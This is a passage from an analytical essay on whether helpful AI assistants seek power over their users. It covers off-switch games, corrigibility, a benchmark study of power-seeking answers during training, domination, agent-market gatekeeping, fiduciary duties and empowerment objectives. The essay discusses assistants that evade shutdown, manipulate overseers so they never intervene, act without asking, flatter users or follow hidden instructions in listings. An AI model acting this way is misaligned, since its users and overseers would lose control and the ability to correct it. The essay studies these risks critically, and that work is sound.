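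A defender can reply that training doesn't pick values as reliably as a good upbringing does. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, and argue that an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach is closer to how developers make assistants, though it still assumes that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it.

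In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an agent's desires might be random and finds that rationality then produces only biases. Such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. A bias could be small, such as a 12% chance of taking one of ten actions instead of 10%. A draft of the same work, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives no better than even odds that the agent promotes its own survival or acquires resources. One weakness is that nothing in the model makes money more widely useful than anything else, so the model may leave out the feature of money that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

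Tarsney defends a limited version of premise 2. If one position improves on another in every direction, any agent that cares about outcomes will choose it, and will take a small risk to get it. Most real positions don't compare so neatly. In an example adapted from one of his proofs, Ruth will end up in one of four flats, each equally likely, and her assistant can gain one of two permissions. A veto lets it rule out one flat, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. A boost lets it raise one flat's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

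| Ruth's taste | Chance of a flat she likes, with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| She likes every flat but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| She likes only one flat | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which permission serves the assistant better depends on what Ruth likes. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Predictions improve for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would be tempted by such power unless gaining it meant giving up a great deal or they were already doing very well without it.

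### What remains when the goal is to help

Ruth's assistant has a specific goal, to help her, rather than a random one. We can therefore go through Bostrom's list and ask whether each item would serve that goal, without counting how many other goals it would serve.

Survival matters less to an assistant that aims to help than the coffee robot example suggests. A robot whose goal is to fetch the coffee itself fails if it is shut down, but if its goal is for Ruth to have coffee when she wants it, that goal can still be met after she switches it off, because she can use another robot or make the coffee herself. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on why capable agents might weaken human oversight, leaves out goals that an agent can complete by delegating them. The robot would still have a reason to resist shutdown if it expected Ruth to go without coffee. An assistant that aims to maximise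 its own ratings has a stronger reason, because it gains nothing from ratings that go to its replacement.

Keeping its goals unchanged isn't much of a problem either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Even if it does, the goal of giving Ruth what she wants doesn't commit the assistant to any one of her plans. If she decides to stay near her father, the assistant can serve the same goal by cancelling the viewings.

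Resources, information and influence are harder to dismiss, since they would help with nearly everything Ruth might want. But an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it's useful. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

One person's power also needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, and who would all agree if any of them suggested different ones. Each has complete power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, so an assistant that wants only what Ruth wants has little reason to compete with her for control.

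The assistant has more reason to seek power if it thinks it knows Ruth's interests better than she does, the case Clark examines. Suppose it is certain that it knows what is good for her and sees no value in her corrections. It expects to do her 10 units of good over the next year if it keeps its access, but there is a 20% chance that she will withdraw that access at the start, in which case it will do none. Her freedom to withdraw access therefore lowers the expected good to 8 units. If the assistant could cut that chance to 5% by making itself indispensable, the expected good would rise to 9.5.

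Harming Ruth would defeat this assistant's goal, but managing her so that she never uses her veto would not, unless the assistant counts control over her own affairs as part of her good. It could gain at most the 2 units by managing her, so an assistant whose user rarely intervenes has little reason to do so.

Counting control as part of welfare protects Ruth better than it protects a provider's staff. An assistant might add up the welfare of 100 million users, 100 of whom can shut it down. Even if manipulating those 100 people wiped out all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in a million, and a tiny improvement for everyone else would outweigh it. To close this gap, Clark suggests that the goal could forbid the assistant from violating people's autonomy, or count everyone as worse off when nobody can hold the system to account.

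So a weaker version of premise 2 holds for a helpful goal. The assistant has little reason to want survival for its own sake, but it often has reason to want more information and influence, and sometimes less interference. Whether it should act on those reasons depends on premise 4.

### The user's wish to stay in charge

In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, gave the most direct reply to premise 4. He argues that users want to stay in charge, so an assistant that gives them what they want will help them do so. He calls an AI system corrigible if, among other things, it helps people notice and fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and keep effective control of their resources.

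Christiano hoped to get this from *act-based agents*. Such an agent chooses each action by asking what the user would want it to do now, instead of pursuing a long-term outcome on her behalf. Ruth may badly want a flat and still not want her assistant to hold a spare payment permission in case it proves useful. An act-based assistant wouldn't take the permission, even if having it would improve her chances of getting the flat. It wouldn't need to understand all her values to see that she doesn't want it to. Christiano argued that a roughly corrigible agent will help its user find and fix its remaining faults.

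The assistant still has to learn how much Ruth cares about control, and her behaviour may mislead it. If it infers her wishes from approvals she clicks through out of habit, it might conclude that she hardly minds what it does.

The assistant could also change what Ruth wants. After a year of good advice, she may be glad to leave everything to it, and an assistant that serves her current wishes would then take over with her approval. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt describe a corrigible agent as one that follows its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her. Their formal version for shutdown roughly requires that the agent stops when she tells it to, that stopping is safe, and that she still gives the instruction whenever it is warranted. They prove that this version protects her from harm and preserves her autonomy. Without the condition on influence,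 an assistant that obeyed every order to stop could still use flattery or selective summaries to make sure she never gave one.

This condition is the right one to add, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to judge when Ruth would have stopped the assistant if she had seen the situation clearly. They also have to judge which kinds of influence are inappropriate, and the accounts of manipulation disagree about that. A reliable assistant might also fail the test through no fault of its own, because people stop checking a service that rarely goes wrong.

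### An assistant that is unsure what the user wants

Another reply is that the assistant should defer to Ruth because it might be wrong about what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the researchers who proposed the assistance game, shows when this works. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or let her decide. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the action's value is random, and the human knows it while the robot knows only the probabilities. Switching off is worth 0.

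Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to pay a deposit on a flat for its user, Ruth. Paying is worth 10 if she wants the flat and −8 if she doesn't, and the assistant is 60% sure that she does. Paying without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the assistant asks first, and Ruth always answers correctly, it pays only if she wants the flat, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The assistant does better by asking, even though it would probably have been right to pay.

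Now let Ruth give the wrong answer with some probability e, perhaps because she is tired. Asking is then worth 6 − 9.2e, which is more than 2.8 as long as e is below about 35%. The result changes as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Assistant's confidence that Ruth wants the flat | Value of paying at once | Value of asking, if Ruth never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
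| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If she makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable the switch.

This is uncomfortable for a separabilist, because the better the assistant knows Ruth, the weaker its reason to defer. Memory makes it more helpful and also moves it down the table. The assistant may also be wrongly confident. Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that an assistant can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if programmers make a mistake in specifying what the human might want. Clark offers some reassurance that an agent certain of its goal may still expect its overseer to catch errors in how it carries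 the goal out. An assistant that knows Ruth wants the flat might still have reason to ask her to check the account number.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that an assistant that shares the human's goals should sometimes avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

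A second deposit shows how. The assistant has read the contract and knows whether the deposit is refundable, but Ruth doesn't. Ruth knows whether she is leaning towards moving, but the assistant doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and paying is worth:

| | Refundable | Non-refundable |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth leans towards moving | 5 | 3 |
| Ruth leans towards staying | 1 | −5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks and can't explain. If Ruth leans towards moving, she agrees and gets 4 on average. If she leans towards staying, she refuses, because paying looks to her like an even chance of 1 or −5. Her overall average is 2. Now suppose the assistant pays refundable deposits without asking, which gives Ruth 3 on average. When it does ask, she can infer that the deposit is non-refundable, so she agrees only if she leans towards moving, and these cases give her 1.5 on average. Her overall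 average is now 2.25, so the assistant helps her more by paying without asking half the time.

In this example, the assistant could fix the problem by telling Ruth that the deposit is refundable, much as communication removed some of the reasons for hiding information in assistance games. However, Garber and colleagues found that adding limited communication never makes the two players worse off but sometimes leads the assistant to defer less. An assistant that knows far more than it can explain may therefore have reason to act alone, and many people want an assistant because it can keep track of more than they can.

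### Models that may not be maximising anything

The argument so far assumes that the assistant chooses whatever best serves some goal, but a trained language model may not work that way. Clark notes that Alexander Turner, who was lead author on the power-seeking theorems, has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, which might be a habit of answering questions well rather than a plan for Ruth's next year. Premise 1 would then be false, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

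However, an agent can also seek power out of habit, without any long-term plan. If agents complete more tasks when they reserve more computing time than they need, training may teach them to reserve extra everywhere, even where it doesn't help. The shortcut experiments offer little evidence of this, since agents almost never took a shortcut that didn't help with the task.

Another question is how much we can learn about a model's conduct from its good answers. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research and explained why that would be wrong. Thorstad concludes that systems which understand language are much less likely to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm.

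*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, disputes this kind of inference. It argues that models may have odd drives that merely coincide with helpfulness in ordinary conditions, and that chatbots have fed users' delusions even though they can explain why doing so is harmful. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. The model had learned something like helpfulness that gave little weight to the players' freedom to move. Such cases show that a model can know what people want without acting on it, but they don't show that models seek power in general, and they come from models that developers have since replaced.

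### Power-seeking answers during OLMo-3's training

If optimising a model towards an objective makes it seek power, signs of power-seeking should become more common as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for these signs in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally was trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code.

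The researchers gave 16 saved versions the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception, and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. In one, the model helps to organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers with at least 0.5 counted as power-seeking. The counts below follow from the reported rates:

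| Point in training | Power-seeking answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may also be partly due to chance, because the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. The later fall was steadier and left the final model significantly below its starting point. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last versions.

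These results are evidence against the simple prediction that more optimisation brings more power-seeking. They are weaker evidence about whether the aim of helping leads to power-seeking because, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. A reward for managing someone's affairs over several months might give it more reason to do so.

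The measurements are also rough. With 76 tasks, a single changed answer moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o's classifications in 69% of cases on average, and in only 55% at step 200, so the height of the peak depends heavily on which model classifies the answers. Some tasks also come close to requesting a devious answer. The climate task, for example, calls for steps that "humans may not immediately notice".

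Above all, the benchmark scores what a model writes about an imagined situation. The final model may no longer tend to reason about avoiding shutdown, or it may only be less likely to write that reasoning down. Running the same saved versions through the shortcut tasks would show whether their actions change in the same pattern as their benchmark scores.

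## Power that is held but not used, and who holds it

Suppose Ruth's assistant never seeks more power than she gives it. It can read and send all her mail, pay from her bank account and sign forms in her name. In three years it has used this access only as she would have wanted. Nobody has deceived her and she has lost no money, but she may have lost some freedom, depending on how freedom is defined.

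### The master who never interferes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses a standard example from the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, to test the familiar view that a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with her choices. A slave has a well-meaning master who is entitled to whip him but mostly leaves him alone. On this view, the slave has a good deal of freedom, and he gains more as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Many people find that hard to accept, even if they agree that his life is getting better.

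The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. A slave's kindly master has that power whether or not he uses it, so the slave would be freer if a law limited the master's authority, but not if the master became kinder. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit as saying that open doors aren't enough, and that there must also be "no doorkeeper who can close a door", or jam or conceal it.

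Ruth has lost no freedom if freedom is non-interference, and her assistant has probably given her more choices by finding flats she would have missed. But if freedom is non-domination, she may now be choosing only with the assistant's permission. She invited the assistant in and can dismiss it, so the comparison with slavery is far too strong, but it helps show which facts matter.

### When a power counts as domination

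In the seminar draft *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Ruth's assistant could interfere by deleting a landlord's offer, replying so late that the rent goes up, or describing the flat wrongly.

Power dominates a person, and not just one of her choices, only if it extends to her basic liberties, the choices that are important for flourishing in her society. Pettit's examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating with others, moving home and entering contracts, and Ruth's assistant has a part in all four. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas uses Pettit's account to argue that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, so even some innocent-looking systems dominate people.

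The claim that Ruth is dominated therefore has four parts:

- Somebody has the power to interfere in her basic liberties.
- They can use it at will, without a check that she controls.
- Whoever has the power is an agent and knows about it.
- Being subject to such a power is bad for her even if nobody uses it.

The assistant's access makes it clear that somebody could interfere. Everything else is open to dispute.

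### Whether unused power matters

Some critics say that non-domination is only an obscure name for being secure against interference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth has savings of £20,000. One assistant can spend all of it and has a 0.1% chance each year of emptying the account. A less reliable assistant has a card with a £200 limit and a 10% chance each year of wasting all £200. Her expected loss is £20 a year either way. Pettit's view favours the card, because the other £19,800 doesn't depend on anyone's good conduct. Oberman's measure of what a user can guarantee for herself also favours the card.

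The critics can agree that the card is better without accepting Pettit's theory, because one loss of £20,000 would hurt Ruth more than a hundred losses of £200, and she has no way to check the figure of 0.1%. Pettit's claim is that even if she knew the assistant would never misuse the account, she would still lose standing. People pass his "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ruth may never feel deference towards her assistant, but she fails the test if she hesitates to criticise its provider in public because the provider could suspend the account she uses to run her life, even if it never does.

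The same dispute arises about far more capable systems. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that a superintelligent AI would dominate humanity even if it were friendly, as kind owners dominate their pets. He says that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it could resist it, and that nobody could resist a superintelligence.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, which many people would reject. He then compares two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one, a friendly AI can't act against humanity's interests, and the attack goes ahead. In the other, the AI can and does stop it. Luck thinks the second future is better even though the AI dominates people in it, and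 concludes that we should want an optimal amount of freedom rather than the maximum. He adds that parents must have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would also deprive the children of care and intimacy.

Neither example does much to justify the power over Ruth. The AI in Luck's better future protects third parties, whereas her choice of flat threatens nobody, and Luck doesn't argue that adults are like children. His examples do show that other goods can outweigh a loss of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that children's rights were an improvement because they reduced parents' arbitrary power, even though some of it has to remain. By the same reasoning, Ruth has a complaint only about power, such as unlimited access to her savings, that she could remove without losing help she values more.

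### Ruth agreed to all of it

Ruth granted each permission herself, but consenting to a power doesn't remove it. An employee who signs a contract may still have a boss who could fire her for her political opinions. Pettit warns that people in need may accept contracts under which others are likely to dominate them. Ruth isn't in that position now, though she might be if landlords started dealing only with people's agents.

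Consent does more to prevent domination when the person keeps control of the arrangement. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and he answers to her for keeping them. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, could use the same arrangement. The assistant would turn down tonight's order, but she could cancel the rule with 24 hours' notice.

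If Ruth tells her assistant to pay one deposit on a flat below a certain rent, her instruction resembles Andrea's. An instruction to "handle everything" doesn't, because it sets no terms she could hold the assistant to.

Philosophers disagree about how much control is needed to keep power from being arbitrary. On a procedural account, power isn't arbitrary if it is reliably constrained by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. On a democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or through institutions. Strict legal limits on assistants could satisfy the procedural account even in a country where Ruth had no vote. A provider's published rules satisfy neither account if the provider can rewrite them whenever it likes.

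### What it costs to leave

Ruth can also withdraw her consent. Niko Kolodny, the philosopher to whom Pettit's draft responds, holds that an inequality of power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. Ruth can disconnect her mail and bank account in a few minutes, which seems to make escape easy, but the harder part comes afterwards, when she has to manage without the assistant or teach a new one about her life.

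Suppose switching to another assistant would take £300 worth of Ruth's time and trouble, and she expects to use one for two more years. Her provider starts steering her towards partners that charge slightly more. Even if she knows exactly how much extra she is paying, she does better to stay as long as it comes to less than £300 over the two years, or £12.50 a month. If better tools reduce the cost of switching to £60, the provider can cost her only £2.50 a month before she has reason to leave. Easier switching therefore limits how much a provider can interfere without giving her reason to leave, but still allows some interference. The limit may be much higher for interference that Ruth doesn't notice.

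Leaving also tends to get harder for Ruth the more help she has had. After three years she may have forgotten how to compare contracts, so that her only real alternative is another assistant. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which is about superintelligent systems, argues that a formal power to override them is not enough if people are unable to use it in practice. It contrasts this with independent central banks, whose mandates legislators can change and occasionally do. Ruth could try something similar by doing without her assistant for one week a year. She would learn how hard it would be to leave and keep some of the skills she would need to do so.

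Revoking access also takes effect only from that point on. It doesn't recall a letter the assistant has already sent, and it doesn't necessarily erase what the assistant has learned, as the rules for ChatGPT's memory showed.

### The assistant or the company behind it

It isn't obvious that software can dominate anyone. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't be dominating agents because they have no will, and that replacing officials with them could even reduce domination. They add the condition that the algorithm must not simply transmit its creators' will.

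Pettit's own definition of an agent is less demanding. A system counts as an agent if it reliably achieves a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He applies this to people and organisations, but an assistant that looks for another flat when the first is no longer available seems to qualify. He also requires a dominator to know that it has the power. Ruth's assistant can list its permissions and use them in a plan, but whether that counts as knowing depends on how strictly one defines the word.

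The provider is a much clearer case. It is an organisation with aims, it knows what access its assistant has, and it can change the assistant's instructions or replace the model overnight. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) takes this view of coercion, arguing that an AI system is only the means and that the people who decide how to align it are the primary coercers. So even if assistants have no will, Ruth may be subject to the will of a company.

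Pettit distinguishes an agent that can interfere now from the possibility that one will appear. A provider that could redirect Ruth's assistant tomorrow already has power over her, while a thief who might one day break into the system does not. She has good reason to worry about both.

The party that gains from an assistant's influence may be different again:

| How the assistant influences the user | Who set the direction | Who gains |
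|---|---|---|
| It lists certain landlords' flats first because they pay commission | The provider | The provider and those landlords |
| It recommends a flat because the listing contains hidden instructions to AI agents | The landlord | The landlord |
| It flatters her because training rewarded high ratings | Nobody in particular | Perhaps the provider, if she stays longer |
| It argues for one measure of productivity, as at Greenfields | A coin flip | Nobody |

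The Greenfields agents had a large effect without benefiting anyone, so strong influence is no evidence that somebody is profiting. If a provider could sell the top place in Ruth's results but chooses not to, it still has that power, even though it gains nothing from it.

### Personal agents as gatekeepers

Power over a user matters more when a few companies hold it over nearly everyone. In a June 2026 statement, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, asks how someone who buys an airline ticket through an agent can know that it found the best fare and didn't take a cut. In November, Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) extended the argument to the whole market.

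Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers. Colville argues that these companies want to become the single interface through which people shop, read the news, deal with government services and talk to their families. A company that dominated this market could charge merchants heavily to reach customers, favour its partners and advertisers, and set prices according to what it knew about each buyer. It could also influence what people learn about politics. Colville thinks established companies have a head start because they can build agents into products people already use, and counts 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft.

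OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already hold more than 84% of the market between them, according to *AI agents*, an opinion from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence. The opinion also finds that the histories agents keep about their users make switching costly and difficult. Agents still have little hold over shopping, however. Less than 5% of online shops' traffic comes from them, though the regulator says this could reach 20 to 25% by 2030.

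Colville concedes that the risks are lower in a competitive market where users can easily change agents, and there is a serious case that we have such a market. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the market-oriented research centre ICLE, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have risen as they did if the established giants had been able to extend their dominance into AI. It also argues that network effects are weak. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but Ruth gains little when her friends use the same assistant. ICLE worries that regulating before the market has settled would discourage innovation.

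Switching assistants has also become easier. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, reports that most major chatbots let users download their conversations, and that Claude can import a summary of what another assistant remembers. In *ICYMI* (2026), Google invites people to bring chat histories and summaries from rival apps into Gemini. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, calls the switch simple for people who know where to look.

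European law already covers part of the problem. In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer find the European Union's Digital Markets Act "surprisingly well-suited" to AI agents in the near term. The Act requires dominant operating-system companies to let users uninstall a pre-installed agent that isn't essential, and to give rival agents the same access to a device's features as their own agents get. In some cases, these companies must also show users a choice of agents.

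These points weaken Colville's prediction that established giants will win, but they do less to rule out gatekeeping. Two of the three leaders in the French figures are newcomers, and a newcomer can be a gatekeeper too. Weak network effects don't make it easier to leave an assistant that holds a user's history. Exporting that history helps, but it also gives a second company the same intimate knowledge. Ruth would probably still have to reconnect her accounts and write new rules for payments.

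Competition also disciplines companies only for faults that customers can detect, and most of Sabour and colleagues' participants called advisers helpful even when the advisers had a hidden aim. A market full of such customers would reward assistants for being pleasant, and every provider could take commissions without losing many users. Portability makes Ruth less dependent on any one company, but it doesn't give her any say over what a company does while she stays with it.

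### What doctors, lawyers and trustees owe their clients

People faced this problem long before AI. A patient can't check her surgeon's judgment during the operation, and a child can't supervise the trustee who manages her inheritance. Societies allowed this power but attached *fiduciary duties* to it, which oblige the person who holds it to act for the client. The details vary by profession and country, but the core duties are loyalty, reasonable care, confidentiality and openness about conflicts of interest.

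A trustee's duty of loyalty can be very strict. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held a market lease on behalf of a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have renewed it. Under a rule like this, no one has to prove bad faith. Such a rule would suit AI assistants, because their motives are at least as hard to establish as a trustee's.

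Doctors and lawyers have further duties. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had developed a valuable cell line from his patient's cells, and the California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research and financial interests that may affect their medical judgment. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the aims of a case. The client can dismiss the lawyer at any time, and the lawyer must then hand over the papers the client is entitled to. Together, these duties address consent, conflicts of interest and the difficulty of leaving, and someone other than the professional enforces them.

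Sally Hubbard, who wrote the report behind the Open Markets Institute's statement, proposes applying traditional fiduciary duties to AI agents that do the work of human agents. She would add audits, protection against surveillance, and rules to help different companies' systems work together. The legal scholar Jack Balkin earlier argued for treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". Under duties like these, Ruth's provider could not secretly take commission on her flat, use her father's illness to sell her insurance, or keep her files when she left.

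The analogy fails in several ways. A court can strike off a lawyer, but a model has no licence or savings to lose, so the duty would have to fall on the provider. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that the directors of such companies already owe duties to their shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. A law could put users first, but a company that earns its money from advertising might then have to change its business.

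A lawyer is also usually hired for a definite matter, such as a house sale, and the work can be judged by the standards of an established profession. A general assistant advises Ruth about her job, her father and her diet, and no profession has settled what reasonable care would be across all three. The duty of loyalty leaves a similar gap. It forbids a provider to profit from steering her, but no one profited at Greenfields, and the agents' advice was defensible. A lawyer who habitually mentioned one reasonable option first would be unlikely to breach any duty, and the harm would be limited to her own clients, whereas a model that did the same could steer millions of people toward that option.

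Scale also creates conflicts of interest. Ruth and her landlord may both use assistants from the same provider to negotiate her rent. A law firm generally can't represent both sides of a dispute, and where the rules let it act for clients with conflicting interests, it needs their informed consent. Under the same standard, the provider would have to tell Ruth about the conflict before the bargaining starts, keep what it knows about her savings from the landlord's assistant, and let her bring in an agent from another company.

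## Objectives and rules that protect the user's own power

Fiduciary duties would bind Ruth's provider from outside. A developer can also build some protection into the assistant by training it towards an objective that takes her power into account, or by giving it written rules about how to treat her.

### How a faithful assistant can narrow the choices

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems need a separate objective to protect human agency, the capacity of people to control their own lives and goals. They claim that people would lose agency even if AI systems were truthful, coerced nobody, sought no power and did what people intended.

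The problem is that the assistant also influences what the user intends. Suppose Ruth's assistant stops suggesting flats in districts she has skipped a few times. She then chooses from a shorter list, so her next choice is easier to predict and the next list is shorter still. Each list fits what she intends at the time, so an assistant that aims only to serve her intentions has no reason to lengthen it. Ruth may not notice that her options are narrowing. Mitelut and colleagues discuss psychology and neuroscience research on how people can feel in control of an action without being its cause.

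In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, repeated recommendations amplified small chance biases. When the simulated systems could also affect people's values, they changed those values drastically, even with an influence ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Because these are toy models, they show only that a faithful assistant could deplete its user's agency. The researchers also have superhuman systems in mind, not today's chatbots.

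Mitelut and colleagues expect a reply much like Christiano's argument about corrigibility, that a system which understood people's intentions would protect their agency anyway. They still want the system to treat agency as a separate and primary goal, because people's intentions are a poor check on a system that can reshape them. They also expect AI systems to do more and more of the evaluating. Ruth's assistant would then judge which of her choices reduced her agency too much, and this would give it considerable power over her.

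People also often want to delegate decisions. Ruth doesn't want to compare removal firms, and an assistant that made her do it for the sake of her agency would be overriding a reasonable choice. Penalizing every decision she hands over would discourage most of the help that people want from an assistant. Mitelut and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by considering the agency a person will have later, not how many choices she makes today. Letting the assistant pick the removal firm won't reduce Ruth's agency next year, but if it handles every contract for three years, she may no longer be able to judge one herself.

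### Measuring empowerment in bits

To train an assistant to protect agency, a developer needs a way to measure it. A common candidate is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions affect later states, using the *mutual information* between the action A and the later state S:

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is how uncertain an observer is about what Ruth will do, and H(A | S) is how uncertain the observer still is after seeing the result. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Suppose Ruth can tap one of four listings to book a viewing:

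| Situation | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Each tap books a different flat, and she is equally likely to tap any of them | 2 bits |
| Every tap books the same flat | 0 bits |
| Each tap books a different flat, but she taps the one near her father 97% of the time and each of the others 1% | 0.24 bits |

In the last row, Ruth has as many options as in the first, but she has made up her mind. The original definition allows for this by taking the highest value over all the ways she might act, which is 2 bits in both rows. That maximum is hard to calculate in large environments, so recent work on assistants often uses *effective empowerment*, which depends on how she actually acts. Taken literally, this measure gives an assistant a reason to keep Ruth undecided.

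Both versions have a practical advantage over an assistance game, because the assistant only has to keep the user's actions effective, which doesn't require working out what she wants.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train coding assistants. An ordinary assistant may write a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop:

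1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each piece of text after the cut, given only the program so far.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a cut-off, the *stopping threshold*.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the stopping threshold is a combined probability of 0.80, and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40. The combined probability is about 0.90 after three pieces and 0.36 after four, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

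The method follows from the formula for mutual information, which can never exceed H(A), the entropy of the user's actions. If anyone could predict what the programmer will type next, typing it gives her almost no influence over the program. When the assistant types it for her, she reaches a real decision sooner.

Ellis and colleagues had 18 people work on a Python problem with two assistants in a double-blind study. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text). 78% of participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. Both rates were low, but Empower's was 31% higher. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so participants accepted roughly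 17 of its suggestions on average and 21 of the other assistant's.

The 78% measures approval, not power. Empower's suggestions were less frequent and about half as long, so people may simply have liked being interrupted less. Ellis and colleagues found no reliable difference in how relevant people thought the suggestions were.

They also tested whether the assistants helped a simulated programmer, played by a language model, solve problems. Assistants trained with Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, nearly tripling it. The baseline had learned from the same programs but without the stopping rule. The model that played the programmer had written those programs, so its code was probably easier to predict than a real person's would be. Empower also beat the baseline when a different model played the programmer.

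This is encouraging for the separability thesis because, in competitive programming at least, an assistant was more useful when it left decisions to the programmer. But the result depends on whose empowerment the assistant maximises. Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would produce a general power-seeking agent.

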